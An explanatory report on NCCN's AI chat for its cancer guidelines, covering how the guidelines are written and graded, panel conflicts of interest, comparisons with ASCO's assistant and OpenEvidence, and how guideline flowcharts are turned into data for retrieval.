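# NCCN's AI chat for its cancer guidelines

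## What NCCN launched and the guidelines behind it

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) is a not-for-profit alliance of US cancer centers. It publishes the NCCN Guidelines, recommendations on cancer treatment, prevention, screening and supportive care that expert panels write and revise throughout the year. Oncologists use them to choose treatments, and US insurers use them to decide which treatments to pay for. On 1 December 2026 NCCN added an AI chat to the NCCN Guidelines Navigator, the free interactive web version of the guidelines. Users can type a question in ordinary language and get a written answer. Before that, they had to search by keyword, use a table of contents or click through a flowchart to find something in the Navigator.

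NCCN also began selling Navigator Plus AI, a subscription that includes education credits, fuller printing and more chat than the free version. The launch added a chat history and new options for printing and viewing a guideline. For hospitals and software companies, NCCN announced tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources.

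A large language model (LLM) writes the chat's answers. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large amount of text, and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It produces an answer one piece at a time, and nothing in that process checks whether a sentence is true, so it can write a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. Software makers reduce this risk by giving the model passages from a trusted source along with the question. The chat's source is the NCCN Guidelines, so the quality of an answer is limited by the quality of the recommendation it draws on.

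### How a recommendation gets into the guidelines

According to NCCN's *About Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 63 panels write the guidelines, with more than 1,900 clinicians and researchers from 33 member institutions. Each member institution normally has one seat on a panel. The panel includes the specialties that treat the disease, and NCCN tries to add a primary care physician and a patient advocate. Members receive no pay for this work beyond their ordinary salaries.

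NCCN revises every guideline at least once a year. According to its *Development and Update of Guidelines*, the process starts with an institutional review, in which specialists at the member institutions read the current guideline and comment on places where new data have changed the standard of care. NCCN staff collate the comments and search PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers, for key work published since the last update. Outsiders, including drug companies, can ask the panel to consider a topic if they write at least four weeks before the meeting.

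The panel then discusses every comment and request. At least half of the members must attend. Members vote on every outside request and on any substantive change that results from the discussion, such as a new therapy, a different sequence of treatments or a new evidence label. NCCN's *The Room Where It Happens* (2025), a set of slides for oncology fellows, shows the remaining steps. Staff update the flowcharts, the discussion text and the products derived from them, such as a drug compendium and chemotherapy order templates. The chair, the vice chair and then the full panel review the new version before NCCN posts it on its website. The meetings are confidential, but NCCN publishes the vote totals and the outside requests.

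Between annual meetings, the chair can call an interim meeting when results from a major trial come out or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug. These meetings are usually held by phone or video, under the same voting rules. *The lifecycle and evolution of new regimens* counted 50 versions of the guideline for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, between January 2000 and April 2021. The median time from the first presentation or publication of data on a regimen to its listing was 15 months, and a quarter of regimens took 37 months or more. Some of that delay presumably reflects caution, since the first data often come from small trials.

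NCCN's drafting rules allow a panel to leave out situations it expects in 5% of cases or fewer, so someone asking about an unusual patient may find no recommendation. Under the same rules, the order in which a guideline lists options has no meaning unless the panel says it does.

People who call NCCN's content "vetted" mean that it has gone through this cycle, in which specialists comment on a guideline and a panel discusses it and votes on the substantive changes. The vetting covers the text that NCCN publishes, but not the chat's answers, which the LLM writes anew for each question and no panel member reads before the user does. Vetted recommendations also don't necessarily have strong evidence behind them, since panels approve many based on their members' experience. NCCN labels those recommendations.

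### The labels on a recommendation

That label is the category of evidence and consensus, which combines judgements of how strong the evidence is and how far the panel agreed. *Prostate Cancer Biomarkers with a Focus on Galectin-3* reproduces NCCN's wording, which defines high-level evidence as at least one randomized phase III trial or a robust meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of several trials). NCCN sets the thresholds for agreement as percentages, and the last column of the table converts them into votes for a panel of 35. The lung cancer panel was that size when its chair described it in Newswise's *Final Roundtable of the NCCN 20th Annual Conference Explores Essential Characteristics*.

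| Category | Evidence | Panel vote in favor | Votes out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level | At least 85% | 30 or more |
| 2A | Lower-level | At least 85% | 30 or more |
| 2B | Lower-level | At least 50%, under 85% | 18 to 29 |
| 3 | Any level, with major disagreement | At least 25% | 9 or more |

The same drugs can have different categories at different nodes, or steps, in a guideline's decision tree. Glaus, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories*, looked up the category that NCCN gave each new drug when it first entered the guidelines. The combination of encorafenib and binimetinib, for advanced melanoma with certain mutations in the BRAF gene, entered in the top two categories, as category 1 for previously untreated patients and category 2A for patients who had already had some treatment.

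If 25 of 35 panel members backed a regimen on lower-level evidence, it would go in as category 2B. If only 12 backed it, it could still go in as category 3. A treatment can thus appear in the guidelines even though most of the panel voted against it, which qualifies NCCN's general statement that it considers all its recommendations appropriate. Recommendations in these lower categories are rare. Among the 176 patient populations that Glaus and colleagues studied, one had a category 3 recommendation and none had a 2B.

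Most recommendations are category 2A. A recommendation with no category shown is also 2A, not category 1.

Some guidelines add a category of preference, which ranks the regimens for the same situation. "Preferred" regimens have superior efficacy, safety and evidence and, where appropriate, are affordable. "Other recommended" regimens may work somewhat less well, cause more harm, have less mature data or cost significantly more for similar results. "Useful in certain circumstances" marks regimens for selected patients, whom the recommendation defines. For example, OncLive's *Experts Unpack the Most Notable NCCN Guideline Changes Heading Into 2026* reports that one regimen for the first treatment of non-small cell lung cancer with an EGFR gene mutation moved up to category 1 and preferred, while lazertinib was labeled "useful in certain circumstances".

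The two kinds of label describe different things, so a preferred regimen can be category 2A if it is the best available choice in a disease with few large trials.

Insurers also use NCCN's recommendation categories to decide what to cover. In its 2025 slides, NCCN estimated that well over 85% of Americans are covered by plans that use the guidelines. Most of those plans pay for category 1 and 2A recommendations, but only some pay for 2B, so an answer that gives the right regimen with the wrong category could mislead a clinic about whether the patient's insurer will pay. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, accepts NCCN's drug compendium as a reference for coverage decisions.

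### How much evidence stands behind the recommendations

Two studies have counted the evidence categories assigned to recommendations in the guidelines for common cancers. *Level of scientific evidence underlying recommendations* (2010) found 1,023 recommendations on staging, treatment and follow-up in the guidelines for ten cancers, of which only 6% were category 1 and 83% were 2A. *Category of evidence and consensus underlying National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines* (2020) repeated the count on the 2019 versions and found 1,818 recommendations, of which 7% were category 1 and 87% were 2A.

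The number of category 1 recommendations roughly doubled between the two counts, from about 61 to about 127 (7% of 1,818). Evidence from large trials accumulated, but the panels added recommendations based on weaker evidence at nearly the same rate. The share of category 1 recommendations also varied by cancer. In 2019, they made up 30% of the treatment recommendations for breast cancer, compared with 10% for lung and for kidney cancer, and the pancreatic and uterine guidelines had none. Neither count found any category 1 recommendations on screening or surveillance, so a question about how often to scan a patient after treatment will almost always lead to expert opinion.

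New drugs get category 1 recommendations more often, as one would expect, since companies must test them before selling them. Glaus and colleagues examined the comparators used in trials of drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2024. They judged these comparators by the rulings of Germany's Federal Joint Committee, a public body that determines the standard treatment a new drug should be compared with. Where a trial had used that standard treatment, an average of 46% of the patient populations had a category 1 recommendation. Where a trial had used some other comparator, the figure was 40%. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −11 to 25, so it may well be due to chance. For drugs with only single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the new drug, the share was 3%.

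The panels clearly mark down a drug tested without a comparison group, but the category is little help in judging whether a comparison was fair. Tislelizumab, a treatment for advanced cancer of the esophagus, entered the guidelines as category 1 based on a randomized trial against older chemotherapy. The German committee held that the right comparison was nivolumab, a newer immunotherapy. Category 1 means that good trials support the drug, but they need not show that it beats the best alternative. The committee's choice is debatable, and Glaus and colleagues acknowledge that other institutions might choose other comparators.

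Glaus and colleagues also complain that category 2A is too broad. It includes both fruquintinib for colorectal cancer, which was tested against an appropriate comparator, and elranatamab for multiple myeloma, which was tested in a single-arm trial. They would like finer divisions within the lower-level categories and a note on what each trial compared.

NCCN acknowledges that much of the evidence available to clinicians comes from small trials, retrospective studies and indirect comparisons, and that in some situations there are no meaningful data at all. Patients in those situations still need treatment, and NCCN believes the considered opinion of a specialist panel serves them better than no advice. That is a fair reason to give the advice, and it also means that users need to see the label with it, whether on the page or in a chat answer.

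### Panel members and industry money

Where evidence is weak, the guidelines depend more on the panel's judgement, so it matters more who pays the panel's members. Under its *Firewall Policy*, NCCN pays for writing the guidelines only with dues from its member institutions, not with industry money. It does accept outside money for distributing them. An AI chat counts as distribution under that division, so the policy would not prevent outside funding for it.

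Individual panel members may have ties to industry, but NCCN excludes anyone with $20,000 or more in income and shares from a single company, or $50,000 or more a year from all companies together. These limits cover the interests of a spouse, partner or dependent children, but not research funds that go to the member's institution, payment for sitting on a trial's safety monitoring board or fees for speaking at accredited education events. Members declare their interests before appointment, twice a year and before each meeting, and NCCN publishes the declarations. A member with a financial tie to a product's maker or a competitor stays out of the discussion of that product unless the chair asks for information. A trial's national lead investigator may discuss the drug being tested but may not vote on it.

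Outside researchers have checked whether panelists follow these rules by using Open Payments, a federal database in which drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors. The first such study, *Financial Relationships With Industry Among National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Authors* (2016), by Mitchell, Basch and Dusetzina, covered the lung, breast, prostate and colorectal panels in 2014. Of 125 panelists, 108 had received industry money of some kind and eight had exceeded NCCN's limits, according to a summary by UNC Lineberger, the North Carolina cancer center that ran the study.

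Two NCCN officials, Robert Carlson and Joan McClure, replied in the same journal. They pointed out that Open Payments is sometimes wrong, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *NCCN Responds to Study Findings on Financial Conflicts of Interest*. After correcting the errors and removing exempt payments, NCCN found that fewer than 1% of the members of all its panels had exceeded the limits in 2014. Carlson and McClure added that guideline panels and companies naturally seek out the same experts. The study's figure was 6% (eight out of 125), but the two figures do not directly contradict each other, because NCCN counted every panel and the study counted four. NCCN has not published its review, so outsiders cannot check the corrections.

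A longer study, *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest policy* (Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2024), suggests that NCCN became stricter after this exchange. It followed 1,092 physicians on the panels for the 20 most common cancers. From 2014 to 2019, between 3% and 6% of sitting panelists a year appeared to exceed the limits. The share was lower in 2020 and 2021, but the pandemic had cut industry payments to doctors generally. In 2014 and 2015, more than four in five of those who appeared to exceed the limits stayed on for at least another year. From 2017 to 2020, only 34 of 73 did, while about nine in ten of the other members stayed. NCCN has said that about half of the apparent breaches come from faulty entries in the database. Saririan and colleagues note that if the 34 who stayed were the ones with faulty entries, enforcement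 would be close to complete.

Recruitment has not improved in the same way. Of the 185 panelists who joined in 2014 and 2015, 5 had been over the limit in the year before, compared with 18 of the 330 who joined from 2017 to 2021. An earlier study by Mitchell and others, *Personal payments from pharmaceutical companies to authors of oncology clinical practice guidelines* (2021), found that new panelists had received more than three times as much industry money as oncologists at the same institutions and at similar career stages. NCCN could apparently find experts with fewer ties if it looked for them, though they might not always be the ones who know a new drug best. All of these studies counted payments without testing whether they changed recommendations.

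### From a long PDF to the Navigator

For most of their history, the guidelines reached readers as PDF files, one per topic. Each file is built around flowcharts that start from a finding, such as the stage of a tumor, and branch according to test results or earlier treatment until they reach one or more recommended options. Many nodes have footnotes, which often give exceptions. Separate "principles" pages cover matters that several branches share, such as surgery, radiation or the list of drug regimens. A discussion section then explains the evidence in prose, with references. *A Computational Method for Systematic Comparison of Clinical Practice Guidelines* broke one uterine cancer guideline down into 20 decision trees with 109 recommended interventions, which depend on 59 different characteristics of the patient or the tumor. A Dutch guideline analyzed in the same study had 17 trees and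 65 interventions.

The files have also become very long. *Changes in Length and Complexity of Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology, 1996-2019* (Kann, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) measured the guidelines for breast, prostate, colon and non-small cell lung cancer. Between 1996 and 2019, the average length rose from 26 to 198 pages, the number of references from 28 to 856, and the number of separate paths through the flowcharts from 30 to 111.

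The guidelines' length is a problem mainly because an answer can be spread across several places. A clinician deciding what to give a particular patient may need the flowchart for the right stage, the regimen list on a principles page, a footnote that rules out a regimen for some patients and a paragraph of discussion on the trial behind it. A text search for a drug's name finds every mention in page order, including those in the reference list, but doesn't show which ones apply to the patient.

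The Navigator, announced on 24 June 2025, was NCCN's first answer to this (NCCN, 2025). The ASCO Post's *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Launches NCCN Guidelines Navigator* reports that testing had begun with colon and prostate cancer, and that rectal cancer followed on 16 June. The content is the same as in the PDF, but the reader moves through it differently. Selecting an answer at a node highlights the path that follows from it, and footnotes open from the place where they apply. NCCN's *Guidelines Navigator FAQ* explains that users can filter a guideline by criteria, which grays out the parts that do not apply. Clicking a category or preference label brings up its definition.

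The plan included AI from the start. In the June 2025 announcement, NCCN promised AI that would make searching "more conversational and intuitive", and it launched the chat a little over 17 months later.

In the meantime, NCCN moved more guidelines into the new interactive format. It added bladder cancer in July 2025 and non-small cell lung cancer and uterine cancers in August, according to the list in *NCCN Updates* (2025). The 2026 additions went beyond treatment to include the guideline on inherited risk of colorectal, endometrial, esophageal and gastric cancer, according to a notice reprinted in OncoDaily's *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Releases New 2026 Updates*. NCCN counted 88 guidelines in June 2025, all of which it intended to convert, and 91 in a 2026 release. Its Navigator page lists the topics available in the interactive format, so a clinic can check there for the cancers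 it treats before planning around the new tools. Every guideline is still available as a PDF.

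## Choosing a way to ask the guidelines a question

NCCN offers its AI chat at three levels of access. Anyone with a free NCCN account gets two chat sessions a month. US clinicians get expanded access if they have a National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number the federal government issues to health care providers. Navigator Plus AI, the paid subscription, includes more chat than the free account.

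Two similar tools use cancer guidelines to answer questions. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), a professional society for cancer doctors, has a chat called the ASCO Guidelines Assistant, which covers only ASCO's guidelines. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool from the company of the same name, draws on journals and on guidelines from many organizations, including NCCN and ASCO.

| Option | Who can use it | Cost to the user | Sources of its answers | Funding |
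|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCCN free account | Anyone who registers | Free, with two chat sessions a month | NCCN Guidelines | NCCN, no advertising |
| NCCN expanded access | US clinicians with an NPI | No subscription; NCCN gives no number of sessions | NCCN Guidelines | NCCN, no advertising |
| Navigator Plus AI | Subscribers | Paid; check NCCN's store for the price | NCCN Guidelines | Subscriptions, no advertising |
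| ASCO Guidelines Assistant | ASCO members | Free to members | ASCO guidelines | ASCO, which built it with Google Cloud |
| OpenEvidence | US clinicians with an NPI; others can try it without an account | Free | Medical journals, NCCN and ASCO guidelines, other licensed sources | Advertising and venture capital |

For a US oncologist who wants to know what NCCN recommends, expanded access is the place to start. OpenEvidence suits questions that go beyond the guidelines, such as what a recent trial found, and ASCO members can also use the Assistant at no extra cost. Plus AI suits people who run out of sessions, or who want the education credits and fuller printing anyway. Patients, caregivers and clinicians outside the US will mostly use the free NCCN account, and how much they can ask in its two sessions depends on what NCCN counts as a session.

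### What NCCN's three levels give each user

NCCN does not define a session on the Navigator's help page, which in its January 2026 version covered logging in, filters and footnotes but had no entry on the chat. If a session is a whole conversation, a user could ask about a first treatment, its side effects and then scans, using only one of the month's two sessions. If every question counts as a session, the same conversation would exceed the allowance. NCCN also gives no figure for the "expanded" level. A clinic that plans around either level should first ask NCCN's user support what counts as a session and how much use "expanded" allows.

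A patient could quickly use up two sessions a month, because questions come in bursts, after a diagnosis or a bad scan. Two sessions would cover preparing for one appointment and making sense of it afterwards. Someone newly diagnosed, who may see a surgeon, a medical oncologist and a radiation oncologist within a few weeks, could run out before the second visit. The guidelines themselves remain free to read without a session limit, and NCCN also publishes free patient versions, which are easier to follow than text meant for specialists.

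A clinician outside the US normally has no NPI and so gets the same two sessions a month as a patient. That is enough for a hard case every other week, but not for routine use. Anyone who wants more has to subscribe. NCCN's panels write for US practice, so an answer may name a drug that the local health system does not supply.

OpenEvidence's usage gives an idea of how much a busy US oncologist would need. According to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, 1.12 million US clinicians were using the tool by September 2026, and they had sent it more than 40 million queries in about 30 days, or roughly 36 per clinician per month. At that rate, two single-question sessions would last less than two days. Even with three questions per session, the oncologist would need 12 sessions a month. The average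 covers every specialty and includes queries unrelated to guidelines, but the free account is clearly too small for daily clinical work.

The NPI is therefore worth entering. Medicare and other insurers use the number to identify who treated a patient, and most US clinicians who bill for care already have one. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants can all get one for free, so expanded access could extend to much of a clinic's staff. The government publishes the numbers in an online registry, so entering an NPI doesn't prove that the user is the clinician it belongs to.

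Whether Plus AI is worth paying for depends partly on what a clinician already buys. An earlier version of NCCN's store page, which did not yet list Plus AI, offered individual subscriptions ranging from $109 a year for update alerts to $679 a year for the drug compendium. These old prices don't show what Plus AI costs. One of the subscriptions, NCCN Guidelines in Practice, cost $129. The ASCO Post reported that it lets people earn credit toward continuing education and maintenance of board certification by consulting the guidelines in any format. Plus AI also includes education credits, so anyone who already pays for Guidelines in Practice could check whether Plus AI would replace it. If it would, they would pay only the difference in price for the chat and the printing.

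### The ASCO Guidelines Assistant

ASCO launched its Assistant on 21 May 2025, using Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform and Google's Gemini models. ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, described the problem it was meant to solve in The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO® Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*. ASCO publishes its guidelines as journal articles and updates them when the need arises and its staff have time. A clinician with a narrow question had to remember whether ASCO had a guideline on the topic, find the article and scroll through it for the answer.

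With the Assistant, the clinician types a question and can ask follow-up questions. Every answer has a reference link that opens the original document in a panel on the right, with the supporting sentences highlighted in yellow. Hudis thinks users should always click the link. The check takes seconds and would catch an answer that the guideline does not support at all. It is less likely to catch an answer that leaves out an exception, because the exception may be in a paragraph that the software did not highlight.

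ASCO also restricted the Assistant to its own guidelines and designed it to tell users when those guidelines contain no answer. Hudis contrasted this with other AI tools, which he said "will almost always give an answer no matter what". A plain "no answer" saves the clinician time and points them to another source, but only if the software detects that the guidelines don't cover the question. Some users pointed out weak answers soon after the launch, and ASCO asks for feedback on every interaction to improve the tool.

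Coverage is the main limitation for someone choosing between the two societies' chats. NCCN's flowcharts follow a patient through the stages of a disease, and NCCN revises each guideline at least once a year. ASCO bases its guidelines on systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a defined question, and publishes them when a panel finishes its review. Users should therefore expect ASCO's Assistant to lack an answer more often than NCCN's chat, and should check the date of the guideline behind any answer about a fast-moving treatment. ASCO does not intend the Assistant as a clinical support tool. It suits a member who wants to know whether and where ASCO has taken a position on a treatment.

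ASCO offers the Assistant free to its members on its website and in its app. Hudis did not say whether Google contributed money or only technology to the project.

### OpenEvidence and its version of the NCCN Guidelines

OpenEvidence has become the most common way for US doctors to ask an AI system a medical question. The company says about 650,000 of them, roughly two-thirds, use it (Boing Boing, *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, 2026, summarizing an NBC News report). Users sign up with a National Provider Identifier (NPI). According to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, people without an NPI can try the tool without an account, but only health professionals get unlimited free use.

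The user asks a question and gets a written answer with citations. Since September 2026 the company has offered three models, which differ in how long they search. The default, Osler, answers in about five seconds. Sackett searches more deeply, for questions that depend on the weight of the evidence, and Snow fully investigates the medical literature before it produces a report.

NCCN licensed its guidelines and related content from its journal, *JNCCN*, to OpenEvidence in November 2025. OpenEvidence already had content from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA journals and several medical societies, according to The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform*. The NCCN content went live in April 2026. When a clinician asks about cancer treatment, OpenEvidence shows the most relevant NCCN algorithm (the flowchart for that situation) beside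 journal evidence and a link to NCCN's website.

NCCN ran its own quality assurance on the oncology content before the release. That is an advantage over a general chatbot, which may have learned from an old copy of a guideline. But NCCN's staff could only test a sample of possible questions, and the model still has to pick the right flowchart and the right branch each time, which is harder than quoting prose. Travis Zack, the company's chief medical officer, has acknowledged that decision trees come naturally to clinicians but "represent a challenge for language models".

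Zack made that remark when OpenEvidence added ASCO's guidelines, figures and flowcharts in May 2026. The company now has both main US sets of cancer guidelines in one tool, so users can see where they differ, which they can't do in either society's own chat. In September it announced it would also add OncoKB, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's database of which genetic changes in a tumor matter for treatment. A clinician who asks about a mutation would see the center's assessment next to the published studies.

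OpenEvidence is also becoming easier to access during a patient's visit. On 3 December 2026, two days after NCCN launched its chat, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital or health system could connect its tool to their electronic health record for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). At hospitals that connect it, the NCCN algorithms would be available in the software doctors already have open.

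It is less clear whether clinicians outside the US get the NCCN content. Boing Boing reports 1.2 million users outside the US, but the April announcement mentions the content only in connection with US oncologists. A clinician elsewhere should run a test question and look for the NCCN algorithm in the answer before relying on OpenEvidence to get around the two-session limit.

### Advertising and other money

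OpenEvidence carries advertising, much of it from drug companies, whereas NCCN stresses that its chat has none. The Miami Herald reports that OpenEvidence's ads appear during the five seconds or so that a user waits for an answer. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) reports that advertising had brought the company's revenue above $100 million a year by February 2026. The company has raised nearly $700 million from investors since its founding in 2021, and a further round of $250 million in September valued it at $15 billion.

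OpenEvidence (2024) states in its advertising policy that the system that writes answers is not connected to the one that displays ads, that it marks ads clearly, and that advertisers can never influence an answer. There is no public evidence that it has broken this promise, though outsiders have no easy way to check. The policy, which the company can change at any time, also allows "contextual advertising", which normally means ads chosen to match what the user is looking at, and "native advertisements", which normally resemble the content around them.

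Even if ads were kept completely separate from the answer, they could still influence the oncologist. An oncologist who asks which drug to give next could see an ad for one of the candidates a few seconds before reading the comparison, and drug companies presumably pay for that placement because they expect it to affect prescribing. A hospital that restricts visits from drug sales representatives might reasonably want to know whether the version in its health record system shows the same ads.

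The company may also gain a more direct interest in the answers. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Forbes that it plans to develop its own potential therapies using data from both Memorial Sloan Kettering and NCCN, Fierce Healthcare reports. If one reached the market, OpenEvidence would be summarizing the evidence on a product it stood to profit from, which a rule about advertisers does not cover.

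NCCN's chat has no ads, which removes one route for industry influence. But many panel members still receive drug company payments, which could affect the recommendations themselves. Those recommendations are the same in both tools, so switching from OpenEvidence to NCCN does not help a clinician who worries mainly about the panels.

### Whether NCCN was first

NCCN's claim to be "first" needs a narrow reading. ASCO had a chat confined to its own guidelines more than 18 months before NCCN did, so NCCN was not the first US cancer organization to offer one. NCCN's chat was also not the first to answer questions using the NCCN Guidelines. OpenEvidence began doing that in April 2026, at least seven months earlier, with NCCN's permission and after NCCN's quality checks. In the November 2025 announcement of the agreement, NCCN's chief executive, Crystal Denlinger, welcomed it as a way to use AI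 to help clinicians reach trusted recommendations.

The claim holds for a chat that answers only from NCCN's own guidelines. That may matter to a buyer who wants that restriction, but it isn't evidence that the answers are better. If anything, a company that enters the market later has had less time to find its product's mistakes in ordinary use.

### One source or many

Hudis argues for a single source because expert panels have vetted everything the tool can draw on, the tool can report when the guidelines don't cover a question, and a user who doubts an answer has one set of documents to check. A model that draws on a wider range of sources may combine a panel's recommendation with a small study that the panel saw and rejected, and present both with equal confidence, so the reader has to work out which source each sentence came from.

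In practice, many questions in a US cancer clinic are about what NCCN recommends, because insurers base coverage on its categories. An oncologist who needs to justify a regimen to an insurer wants the current recommendation and its category. Journal articles on the regimen could help with an appeal, but reading them is a slow way to find out whether the insurer is likely to pay.

One reason to use a wider source is that the guidelines have gaps. Panels may omit rare situations, and a new regimen can take more than a year to be listed. A chat confined to the guidelines can't help in either case. The guidelines also give limited help with a patient's other illnesses, such as heart failure in someone who needs a drug that can damage the heart. OpenEvidence can search for studies on all of these. Samyukta Mullangi, an oncologist and a vice president at OpenEvidence, points out that a community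 oncologist may have to treat every type of tumor alone. She says having the NCCN algorithms in the tool gives her more time to read the primary studies.

A wider search seems least dependable in the cases where clinicians need it most. Gizmodo reports that some of the health care providers NBC News interviewed said OpenEvidence occasionally got answers wrong or exaggerated them, particularly for rare conditions and unusual cases. Studies have found its answers generally accurate, the Miami Herald reports, but an average over common questions can hide failures on rare ones. Citations help only if someone reads them, and most of the doctors NBC asked said they opened the links only when a result surprised them. Doctors with that habit wouldn't check a wrong answer that matched what they expected. NCCN's chat and ASCO's carry the same risk, although a highlighted sentence in one known document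 takes less effort to check than a list of papers.

Hudis said that ASCO keeps its tool narrow partly because broader tools exist, and that ASCO might one day admit other equally qualified sources. For most clinicians, it makes sense to ask the narrow tool first, because it shows whether a recommendation exists, and to search more widely if there is none or if the patient differs from those the panel had in mind.

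Suppose a large trial reports in June that a new combination extends survival, and the NCCN panel has not yet met to review it. NCCN's chat should leave the combination out because it is not in the guideline. OpenEvidence might find the trial and present it beside the older NCCN algorithm. An oncologist who used only NCCN's chat could miss a better treatment. With OpenEvidence alone, the oncologist could prescribe the combination without noticing that NCCN had not listed it, and the patient might first learn this when the insurer refused the claim.

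## How a question becomes an answer

NCCN says that it restricts its AI chat's LLM to the content of the guidelines, that its staff build and check the structured data behind the chat, and that each answer links to the relevant node. It has not published the name of the model or its supplier, how the software searches the guidelines, or any test results.

Chats like this usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to an LLM and instructs it to answer only from those passages. NCCN's description fits RAG, but it also fits software that follows a flowchart one node at a time or gives the LLM a whole guideline. Other groups have built comparable systems, several from NCCN's own PDFs, and have published how they did it and what went wrong.

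### Turning a flowchart into data

A flowchart is a graph in the mathematical sense, meaning a set of nodes with links that run from one to another. Suppose the guideline for an imaginary cancer has five nodes.

| Node | Text | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer confirmed: scan for spread | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Stage II: no spread, remove the tumor by surgery | 4 |
| 3 | Stage IV: the cancer has spread to other organs | 5 |
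| 4 | Give drug A with drug B for 6 months | End |
| 5 | Give drug A with drug B until the cancer grows | End |

Node 5 also has a footnote: leave out drug B if the patient has severe kidney disease.

Nodes 4 and 5 have nearly the same wording, and neither mentions the stage. A doctor reading the flowchart knows the stage from the earlier nodes. The full recommendation for a patient with stage IV disease is therefore the whole path from node 1 through node 3 to node 5.

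*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on such paths. The team used OpenAI's o3 model to extract the decision tree from NCCN's lung cancer guideline, and 13 oncologists traced 121 patients through it. The team scored each system on how much its path overlapped with the oncologists' and, separately, on whether it reached the right treatment. In the five-node guideline, both paths end in drugs A and B, so checking only the drug names would miss a system that had taken the wrong branch.

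Real guidelines are much larger. In *Knowledge Models for Cancer Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Ta, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extracted 914 nodes from a 2022 version of the lung cancer guideline and 680 from the breast cancer guideline. In *Why Are Cancer Guidelines Stuck in PDFs?*, software engineer Geiger describes a prototype he built that divided the breast cancer guideline into only 271 nodes. The right size for a node is partly a matter of choice. Geiger also points out that some references loop back to earlier pages, so the guideline isn't strictly a tree.

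The links are harder to recover from a PDF than the text. A PDF typically stores an arrow as a line at a set of coordinates, with no record of which boxes it joins. Ta and colleagues wrote a program that worked out the links from the positions of the lines. When they checked its output by hand for four cancers, they found 44 connection errors among 2,329 nodes.

*Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which reads page images as well as text, to turn NCCN's prostate cancer guideline into a graph. Human reviewers had prepared a reference graph with 32 nodes and 56 links. An earlier method, AutoKG, found 25 of the nodes but only 9 of the links. The new method found 30 nodes and 49 links, but it also proposed 22 links that weren't in the reference. Software that followed one of those extra links could recommend the wrong treatment even if the diagnosis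 was correct.

LLMs can also make mistakes with the conditions inside a node. *CPGPrompt* (2026) used an LLM to turn guidelines into decision trees and then checked every tree by hand. The LLM sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet, and it handled conditions about time, such as symptoms lasting more than a certain number of weeks, less precisely.

NCCN has an advantage over all of these groups because it owns the original flowcharts and doesn't have to guess where the arrows go. The Navigator must already store many of these links in some form, because a reader can reveal the paths that a selection has hidden, according to NCCN's help page. In an undated pledge on a US government website, made when it had 27 member centers, NCCN said it was moving its guidelines into databases that link concepts to standard lists of medical terms. With such a list, software can recognize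 that HER2 and ERBB2 are names for the same gene.

The staff check matters because a mistake in a node's data would affect every user who asked about that node. NCCN also has to repeat the work whenever a panel changes a guideline. Software can help find the changes. The program by Ta and colleagues compared two versions of the lung cancer guideline node by node and flagged changes such as "multiple metastases" becoming "multiple lesions".

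### Finding passages by similarity

Suppose a doctor asks, "My patient's cancer has spread to her liver. How long should she take drugs A and B?" Software may first rewrite the question so that it works better as a search query. This matters most for follow-up questions, since a search for "What if her kidneys are failing?" is useless without the earlier question. In *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (Zhou and Chen, 2026), the system that searched guideline text used an LLM to write three search queries for each patient.

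The search usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Software computes an embedding for every passage in advance and stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest.

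The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage d, each with n numbers, the formula is:

similarity(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (length of q × length of d)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Suppose each embedding has just three numbers. The first is how much the text concerns drugs A and B, the second is how much it concerns the duration of treatment, and the third is whether the cancer has spread (1 for yes, −1 for no, 0 if the text doesn't mention it). The doctor's question is (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3. Node 4 gives a number of months, so it scores 2 on duration, while node 5 is vaguer and scores 1.

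| Text in the index | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 4 alone | (2, 2, 0) | 8 / (3 × 2.83) | 0.94 |
| Node 5 alone | (2, 1, 0) | 6 / (3 × 2.24) | 0.89 |
| Node 4 with its path | (2, 2, −1) | 7 / (3 × 3) | 0.78 |
| Node 5 with its path | (2, 1, 1) | 7 / (3 × 2.45) | 0.95 |

If the index contains only each node's text, the search ranks node 4 first, and the patient with stage IV cancer gets the stage II recommendation. Adding the text of the earlier nodes on the path puts node 5 first. In a real embedding, no single number represents one idea so neatly, and the difference between two stages may be only a small part of the total.

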